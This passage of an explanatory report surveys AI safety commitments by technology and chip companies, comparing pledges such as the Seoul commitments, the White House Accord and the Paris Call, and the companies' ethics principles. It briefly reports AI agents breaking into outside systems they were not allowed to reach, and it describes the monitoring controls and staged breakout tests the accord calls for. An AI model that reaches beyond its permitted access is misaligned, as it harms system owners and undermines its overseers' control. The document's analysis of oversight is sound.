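# AI ethics and safety commitments of large technology and chip companies

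## Who makes AI commitments and what forms they take

An AI commitment is a public promise by a company about how it will build, supply or use artificial intelligence. Large technology companies began publishing such promises in the late 2010s, mostly as short lists of values. They have since added testing policies for their most capable models, pledges signed at the invitation of governments, and documents that laws in some places now require them to publish.

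Some of the companies train AI models, some rent out the computers that models run on, and some make the chips inside those computers. These differences matter because no company can keep a promise about something it does not control.

### From the chip to the customer

OpenAI trains its GPT models by running text and other data through thousands of processors for weeks or months to adjust each model's weights, the very large set of numbers at its core. Many of those processors come from Nvidia, a chip designer, which means it designs processors and has other companies manufacture them. AMD and Qualcomm do the same, and Broadcom helps large customers design their own chips. For years, buyers have wanted more of Nvidia's AI chips than it could supply, so Nvidia can influence who gets them and when, within the limits of US export rules. It has little influence after the sale and does not choose,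 for example, what OpenAI trains on its chips.

Nvidia's chips are made by foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Samsung and Intel run rival foundries, and all three buy their most advanced production machines from ASML in the Netherlands. TSMC decides whose designs to manufacture and how to divide its production lines among customers. It knows who the customer is and how the chip is designed, but not which AI model will run on it. It can also stop supplying a customer. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had suspended shipments to the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

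Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to each AI processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this memory. They decide how much to produce and whom to sell it to, but they are about as far removed from how a finished model behaves as a supplier can be.

The finished chips go into data centers. Cloud providers rent out the machines in their data centers, and the largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from cloud providers, including Microsoft. A provider decides who may rent, how much and on what terms, and it can cut a customer off. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry after press reports of mass surveillance. A provider can usually see how much computing a customer uses, but often not what the customer does with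 it.

OpenAI is the model developer, the company that trains the model. It has the most direct control over the model's behavior because it decides what data the model learns from, which requests it should refuse, what tests it must pass, and whether and when outsiders can use it. It also chooses how to release the model. A developer can later withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls, but not one whose weights it has published for download. Developers have long disagreed about which form of release to use. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Meta had published the weights of some of its most advanced models by 2023, while most of its rivals had held back.

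Finally, customers use the model through a product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, or a bank's help desk built on OpenAI's service. Whoever runs the product decides who can use it, what data it can access, and which actions need a human's approval.

Several companies work at more than one of these steps. Google designs AI chips, rents them out, trains the Gemini models and uses them in its search engine. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, run clouds and train models, and both sell access to other developers' models. Meta designs chips and trains models, largely for its own apps. Samsung makes memory, runs a foundry and sells phones with AI features. Nvidia designs chips and trains models. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) mentioned that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was hiring a chip design team. When one of these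 companies makes a promise, the reader has to work out which of its businesses the promise covers.

### Five forms of commitment

Ethics principles are the oldest and broadest form. In them, a company states the general values its AI work should respect, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. Google's AI principles of June 2018, for instance, included the aim of avoiding unfair bias. Such principles can shape a debate inside a company, but they seldom settle a particular case. The Ditchley Foundation, a British conference body that ran the discussions behind a new set of principles, acknowledges this in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). It offers the principles as values and limits "against which we might judge our choices" and writes that the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

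A policy on the company's own use of AI is narrower. It tells staff what they may do with AI tools, and outsiders often never see it. In May 2023 Bloomberg reported that Samsung had barred employees from using ChatGPT and similar services on company devices, after engineers pasted internal source code into one of them. Such policies are routine administration for most companies but matter more for model developers, whose staff work with powerful models before anyone else can.

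A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must act. Meta, for example, promises to stop development if a model reaches its "critical" risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and collects them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The report's December 2025 update lists twelve published frameworks, including those of Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards on how a model is deployed, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development.

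In a joint pledge, several companies put their names to one text, usually at a government's invitation. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its other name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) should have four layers of control:

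- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an external auditor, meaning a person or body outside the company that assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

Some joint pledges cover subjects other than safety. In March 2026 the largest technology companies signed one on electricity bills, which the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) presents as a guarantee that data centers will not raise costs for households. Companies also sometimes agree to terms that the public cannot read. A US order reported in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, without giving the government power to block a launch, according to Tech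 Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The companies accepted the detailed arrangement in August, but Fortune reported that the administration did not plan to publish its terms, including which models it covers and at what thresholds.

Unlike all of these, a duty set by law is not voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

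That duty looks much like the safety frameworks that companies first adopted voluntarily. In July 2023, seven companies signed the White House commitments, eight voluntary promises on safety, security and trust. They agreed to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, but Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the text did not explain how the results would affect a decision to release. A company could find something alarming and release the model anyway without breaking these commitments. Safety frameworks, which began to appear that September, tied test results to actions. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies jointly promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. California then made publishing one a legal duty. The idea went from company policies to a joint pledge to a law in about two years, so a voluntary promise can deserve attention even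 when nobody can yet enforce it.

### Commitments by date, 2018 to 2026

- June 2018: Google publishes its AI principles.
- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection make the 2023 White House commitments.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join the 2023 White House commitments.
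- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments.
- July 2024: Apple becomes the sixteenth company to join the 2023 White House commitments.
- February 2025: Google rewrites its AI principles and drops its list of uses it would not pursue.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes a code of practice that developers can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act.
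- September 2025: California's governor signs Senate Bill 53.
- March 2026: Large technology companies sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on electricity costs.
- June 2026: President Trump orders a voluntary government review of frontier models before release.
- August 2026: Leading AI companies accept the unpublished framework for that review.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord.
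- 9 November 2026: Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security; Google and Meta do not.
- 4 December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles, after talks that included Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.
- December 2026: A White House task force and the developers set the first deadlines under the White House Accord.

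### Six questions to ask of a commitment

The order matters, since there is no point in checking whether a company kept a promise before establishing what it promised.

1. What is promised? Look at the verb and at the conditions attached to it. Developers who signed the Paris Call undertook to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", according to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). That leaves plenty of room to decide that a given evaluation is not appropriate. The same document commits them to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, with no such condition.

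2. By whom? The White House Accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models. On that wording Nvidia's signature covers the models Nvidia builds and leaves its chip sales alone, though chips are where its influence lies. Even the list of names can be unclear. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, whereas the Ditchley Foundation describes participants from those companies as contributors. Corporate changes add to the trouble: reports from September list xAI as a party to the White House Accord, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists SpaceX, which xAI is now part of.

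3. Who can enforce it? Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", and it created no new regulatory requirements. LaCasse describes the deadlines that followed as binding too, then adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one. A promise with no penalty may still hold if customers, investors or a court have some way to press the point, but someone has to be able to name that way.

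4. Was it kept? To answer this an outsider needs a date and something visible. The White House Accord now has both, at least in part. The companies are due to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Even a dated promise can produce an argument. Under the Seoul commitments IBM offered a summary of governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, as METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records. METR does not treat IBM's summary as a safety framework.

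5. Does it fit what the company says elsewhere? Companies speak to investors, lawmakers and customers as well as to the governments that invite them to sign things. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sets the White House Accord beside Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". Those statements are compatible, and together they suggest that Anthropic did not think the accord was enough. A company that told investors the risks were remote while signing pledges about catastrophe would be harder to believe.

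6. What can others build on it? This question looks past the single company. Suppose one developer is willing to try pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development or release of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. It will want to know whether its rivals have promised to stop at a comparable point, and whether anyone could tell if they did not. Cloud providers and chip designers could help only if they had agreed to act on some signal. A list of values gives the developer almost nothing to work with here. Test results in a common format would give it more, and the signatories of the Paris Call have agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations that way.

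## How to read the joint pledges and who signed them

Several companies have to accept the same words before they can sign a joint pledge, and words that suit all of them tend to leave a lot open. To see how much, take one clause at a time and put seven questions to it:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. Is the verb "will" or "should"?
4. Which models does the clause cover?
5. What triggers the duty?
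6. By what date must they act?
7. Who outside the company can see the result?

The table lists answers to these questions for one clause from each of three pledges. The 2023 clause is about red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do.

| Question | 2023 White House commitments: red-teaming | Seoul commitments: halting | White House Accord: external auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
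| Who must act? | The companies that made the commitments | The companies that made the commitments | Companies that train and deploy frontier models |
| What must they do? | Have their own staff and outside experts attack the model | Not develop or deploy the model at all | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work |
| "Will" or "should"? | "Commit to" | "Commit not to" | "Should" |
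| Which models? | Generative models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Frontier models |
| What triggers the duty? | A major public release | The company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Training and deploying frontier models |
| By what date? | None | None for halting; a published safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025 | None at first; since 3 December, hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
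| Who outside can see the result? | Anyone, through the company's published reports | The public, except where disclosure would add to the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information; governments may see more | The auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board |

The Seoul clause is the most demanding, because a company that meets its condition has to give up a model it may have spent heavily on. It is also the hardest to check. The company sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, so outsiders may never learn that it came close to meeting the condition. The red-teaming promise is much less demanding, but its trigger is a public release, which everyone can see.

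As written, the auditor clause is the weakest of the three because the word "should" makes it only a recommendation. However, Mascellino reports that the signatories committed to the accord's measures whether or not lawmakers ever turn them into rules, and in December they set a date for this one. The clause is now close to an ordinary promise for the six signatories, though it is still only advice for every other developer.

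Some verbs are weaker still. Companies that "recognize" or "acknowledge" a problem have not promised to do anything about it, and companies that "work toward" a goal have promised to try but not to reach it. All three verbs appear in the pledges below.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The Biden administration obtained these commitments from seven companies in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has eight parts. The companies promised to:

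- red-team new models for risks that include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and bias;
- work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
- protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
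- develop ways for people to tell that audio or images come from AI;
- publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and what it is not fit for;
- give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These promises differ in how much they would burden a company. The last one describes products that the companies hoped to sell anyway. The promise on weights is more specific. It limits access to people whose jobs require it, and the company must run a program to detect insider threats. The reporting promise is the easiest for an outsider to check, because they only need to see whether a report exists. But companies have to include their tests for dangerous capabilities only to the extent that disclosure is responsible, and each company decides what that means.

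Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and the leading models of 2026 are all far above it. If the threshold rises with the frontier, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its rival's best without these commitments applying to it. The examples favor the fixed threshold, which is also more useful for the public.

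The commitments last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but no one is assigned to decide when that has happened. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, covers frameworks for catastrophic risk but not the labeling of AI-generated images. A company would have a poor argument for dropping all the commitments because of that law, though nothing in the text rules out doing so.

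The administration presented the commitments as a first step and wrote in the same document that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. Three years later, the supporters of the White House Accord made much the same point about their own text.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, during the summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine were American: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, Zhipu and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

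In the opening paragraphs, the companies affirm a list of good practices that repeats the eight 2023 commitments almost item by item. Samsung, Mistral and xAI never signed the 2023 text, so they took on its commitments by signing this one.

The new part is a procedure in which a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds and what it will do if they fail. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. The last step is the promise in the table above that, "in the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system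 at all".

No other joint pledge contains a promise this strong. It covers development as well as release, so a company that finished a dangerous model and kept it for internal use would still break it. It is also written as an obligation, with a condition and a consequence.

The commitments depend on thresholds that each company sets for itself. A company may define them by what a model can do, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use it. Two signatories can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model behavior without either breaking its commitments. Under the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the text does not specify who should be able to do so. Home governments give input on the thresholds only "as appropriate".

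Two other provisions loosen the promise. A company's approach "may evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly, so it could raise a threshold that one of its models was about to cross. The companies also agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks and compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

Each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025, and readers can check the public record to see whether it did.

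### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul. Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to a government research institute. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. Huawei, which designs AI chips as well as training models, is the signatory most similar to Nvidia.

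Much of the content overlaps with the American and Seoul texts. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and support safety research. There is no counterpart to the Seoul clause on halting, so Zhipu, which made that promise in Seoul, is committed to stopping while Alibaba and Tencent are not.

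### The White House Accord

The White House Accord started with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) draws on reports by Semafor and Politico to describe how it came about. In late September 2026, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and the idea came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that executives could bring to their next meeting with President Trump, a White House lunch on 29 September, and circulated a draft beforehand. Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

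These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But the two outlets reported separately and agree on the main point, so it is reasonable to treat the accord as a text that industry wrote and the government adopted. In 2023, the White House had taken the initiative.

The occasion was a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents from several developers got into outside systems they were not supposed to reach.

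Trump posted the accord, a page of text and a page of signatures, on his Truth Social account. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a sentence from it: "We believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord then sets out a four-layer plan for how a company should supervise itself.

Under the accord, a developer's internal controls, meaning the software and staff that watch an AI agent, should track the agent's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training as well as after release. The accord specifically mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into technical systems or use them in unintended ways.

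Controls can fail without anyone noticing, so the accord calls for an internal team to test them. The team might stage a breakout to see whether the alarm goes off, then make sure someone fixes any fault. An external auditor also checks whether the controls work, and its staff don't risk losing a bonus if a product launch is delayed. The internal team, the auditor and the people who run the controls all report to the board committee.

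The design comes from banking and accounting, where regulators have long wanted different people to take risks, check them and audit the checkers. It is sensible, but in banking a regulator oversees the whole arrangement and can fine the bank, while here the top layer is the company's own board.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Deutscher mentions an existing standard for AI safety audits, which a startup called AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies. He also says the six companies had already put several of the pledged practices in place before they signed.

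**The dates.** The accord came with no timetable. The companies agreed one with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, and the White House published it on 3 December. As Stan sets it out, each company is to do three things by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

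Two more follow by 31 January 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary and their deadlines are not legally binding, despite LaCasse's description. A company that misses a date faces no penalty. The wording also lets a company meet the audit deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor does not begin work until summer, and nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. The board item is looser still, since a company only has to aim to hold a meeting.

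The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have only a roadmap to check the company against. Each company sets its own standards, so an outsider would learn little from an auditor's report that a company follows them perfectly unless the company also published those standards.

Still, the dates are useful to journalists and investors. From 1 January, anyone can ask Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX (which now includes xAI) to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be newsworthy.

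### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. About fifty people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

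President Trump and the executives signed the White House Accord, but companies are responsible for building its four layers. The Paris Call assigns some duties to the governments that signed it. They commit to giving whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, and they recognize a need for laws that make clear who is liable for large-scale damage. Governments, researchers and developers commit to jointly building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They also plan a public repository for test results.

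The text on Government.nl is worth reading slowly because the verbs change from one sentence to the next. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they only "acknowledge" the danger that people will strip the safeguards out of models whose weights are public. On incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so a company could do nothing about incident reporting and still comply with that wording.

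The promise to build shutdown mechanisms applies even during training and internal use, which makes it look firm by comparison, but it has gaps when judged by the seven questions. Developers of frontier models "commit" to build the mechanisms for models within their control. The promise has no trigger or date, and no outsider gets to see the mechanism. Above all, it promises only that an off switch will exist. It doesn't commit any company to use the switch in a particular situation, unlike the Seoul pledge, which did so at least in outline.

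The signatories also promise to comply strictly with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with those authorities overseeing them and independent third parties evaluating the models. This could become the strongest sentence in the document, but its strength depends on the standards governments adopt. Where a government has adopted none, a company has nothing to comply with. The best-known corporate signatories are American, and the US government did not join.

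The list of signatories differs between versions of the declaration, so a citation needs to identify the version used. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs) and four civil society groups, including LawZero, the safety organization of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch version of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI and the civil society groups. The wording also differs. The Canadian page calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the French presidency's page, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026),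 adds verification. The Canadian page carries a note that the statement remains open to new endorsements and is being updated, which explains the added countries but not the absence of Sakana AI.

The signatories also include Hugging Face, which is mainly a site where others publish their models, and Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video. It is unclear how far the clauses on frontier developers apply to such firms.

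### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought AI executives together in September 2026 at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang attended. The Ditchley Foundation then worked on a text in confidential discussions and published it on 4 December.

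Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headline principles, summarized here: AI is essential to human progress; caution at the frontier is common sense; AI must serve people and the environment; those who hold power over AI should answer for it; humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest; all of this applies to the physical world as well as the digital one; AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design; people should share its benefits and burdens fairly; AI should create more fulfilling work; and AI should widen access to education, above all for the young and the disadvantaged.

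Hardly anyone would object to these principles, which limits their use. The practical implications under each one are more interesting. Under human accountability, for instance, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about their health, education, security or treatment by the courts. That is specific enough to test against a product, but the seven questions help show what is still missing. It doesn't say who must provide the appeal, so the company that trains a model, the hospital that buys it and the ministry that pays the hospital could each say it is someone else's job. It also sets no date and gives no outside body the task of checking.

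Nobody seems to have signed the principles. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that they carry no list of signatories, and the Ditchley Foundation refers to contributors. It is therefore safer to say that the companies took part than that they signed. The foundation names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, along with unnamed "other major technology companies".

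Some executives commented publicly on the principles. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said "we welcome" them, and Hassabis said that they begin to address questions that technologists should not settle alone. If OpenAI later sold a system that left people no way to reach a human, a critic could fairly quote Osborne's statement against the company. A critic would have less evidence to use against Amazon, whose people only attended.

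The drafting was apparently difficult. Thesis9 reports that the King spoke of robust debate and some disagreement, and said that the principles could never be the final word. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which company, if any, wanted which sentence weakened.

### Who signed what

A dash in the table means the company's name is not on the list. Dumfries House has no signatures, so the last column shows only whether the Ditchley Foundation named the company as a participant.

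| Company | 2023 White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | Signed | – | Signed | – | Took part |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | – | Signed | – | Not named |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | – | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Took part |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | – | Attended, did not sign | – | Took part |
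| Nvidia | Signed, September 2023 | Joined later | – | Signed | – | Took part |
| Apple | Signed, July 2024 | – | – | – | – | Not named |
| IBM | Signed, September 2023 | Signed | – | – | – | Not named |
| Samsung | – | Signed | – | – | – | Not named |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | – | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | – | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | – | Signed | – | Signed | – | Not named |
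| Cohere | Signed, September 2023 | Signed | – | – | Signed | Not named |
| Mistral AI | – | Signed | – | – | Signed | Not named |
| Zhipu | – | Signed | Signed | – | – | Not named |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent | – | – | Signed | – | – | Not named |

The large American companies Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all signed in 2023 and again at Seoul in 2024. In the autumn of 2026, Google and Meta signed only in Washington, Microsoft signed only in Paris, and Amazon signed in neither city. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to sign in both.

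Unless a company explains why it did not sign a pledge, its absence shows only that it did not sign. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch where other executives agreed the White House Accord, but their companies' names are not on it. Google, Meta and Nvidia are not among the ten companies that signed in Paris. A missing signature does not release a company from its earlier promises, so Microsoft and Amazon are still as committed to the Seoul clause on halting as the other signatories.

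Few AI chip suppliers other than Nvidia signed any of the joint pledges. AMD, Broadcom, Qualcomm, Intel, TSMC, ASML, SK Hynix and Micron signed none of the five that have signatures. Samsung signed the Seoul commitments and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but both pledges concern frontier models, not components.

### The argument over the new pledges

Zuckerberg made the best case for the White House Accord outside the White House on the day he signed it, when he called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Six fierce competitors, one of which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, agreed within about a week on a text that calls for outside audits and a role for the board, and half of them might have refused to sign a tougher draft. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington that generally prefers private standards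 to regulation, describes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but he points out that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Later events partly support Zuckerberg. The accord had no dates in September but five by early December, and voluntary texts do not usually get more specific that quickly. The Seoul signatories' Chinese competitors took seven months to produce their own pledge, which included no promise to halt.

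It is hard to call the accord a first step when the industry's 2023 commitments already provided for outside experts to test models and for published reports. The White House said then that laws would have to follow. Three years later, the accord's signatories accept that it "may eventually make sense" to write their measures into law, in Mascellino's paraphrase, but they name no event that would prompt this. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu summed up the terms of the day similarly: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The companies already had several of the practices in place, so it is fair to ask how much the accord changed inside any of them.

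"The whole industry" was an overstatement as well, since two of the largest cloud providers, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, similarly complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that its signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. The lack of shared limits is more damaging, because a pledge without penalties can still coordinate companies if they all promise to stop at the same point. Google could not tell from the Seoul, White House or Paris texts at what point Anthropic will stop. Each Seoul signatory promised to set its own limit, the White House Accord deals with who checks the controls, and the Paris signatories have so far agreed only to build a common framework for evaluation.

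Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but objected to the arrangement behind them. Thesis9 reports that Russell told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. He also criticized governments for using incentives to attract AI firms while those firms warn the public about their own products. That objection applies more strongly to the White House Accord, which the head of one of the companies drafted and the president signed.

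## How to compare the ethics principles of large technology companies

Large technology companies list nearly the same values in their ethics principles, even though each company writes its own. The principles are supposed to cover all of a company's AI work, from a photo app to a contract with an army.

### Seven lists of values

The table gives the main headings of each company's principles. The years come from the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that scores large companies on their social impact.

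| Company | Adopted | Headings |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018, rewritten 2025 | Bold innovation; responsible development and deployment; collaborative progress |
| Microsoft | 2016 | Fairness; reliability and safety; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability |
| Amazon | 2023 | Fairness; explainability; privacy and security; safety; controllability; veracity and robustness; governance; transparency |
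| Meta | 2021 | Privacy and security; fairness and inclusion; robustness and safety; transparency and control; accountability and governance |
| Apple | 2024 | Empower users; represent users; design with care; protect privacy |
| IBM | 2018 | Explainability; fairness; robustness; transparency; privacy |
| Samsung | 2019 | Fairness; transparency; accountability |

All seven companies promise some form of fairness, though Google and Apple mention it only in the text under a heading. All except Samsung name privacy in a heading or just below one. Five companies have a heading for transparency. Apple's four principles omit it, as does the current text of Google's *AI Principles*, which promises to share what Google learns about safety but doesn't promise to explain how its systems work.

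The companies' principles differ most on human oversight. Google promises "appropriate human oversight", and Microsoft's *Principles and approach* says "People should be accountable for AI systems". Amazon's list comes from its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, whose *Responsible AI* includes mechanisms to monitor and steer an AI system but does not specify who steers it.

As in the joint pledges, the verbs affect how much a company commits to. Microsoft writes that AI systems "should treat all people fairly", which describes a result. Amazon defines fairness as "considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders", which a team could do without changing anything. Apple promises to "work continuously to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases", which commits it to keep trying. Apple's privacy principle is firmer because it rules out training the company's foundation models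 on users' private personal data.

A promise of fair results leaves open which kind of fairness a company means. Suppose a bank uses AI to choose among 200 loan applicants, 100 from each of two groups. In the first group 80 people would repay, and in the second 60 would. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, and a critic could object that the approval rates, 80% and 60%, are unequal. The bank could instead approve 70% of each group, but it would then have to turn down ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would not, which a critic could also call unfair. Both approaches fit a promise to treat people fairly, so the promise is not enough unless someone at the bank or its supplier has to choose between them and answer for the choice.

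### How Microsoft turns fairness into a duty

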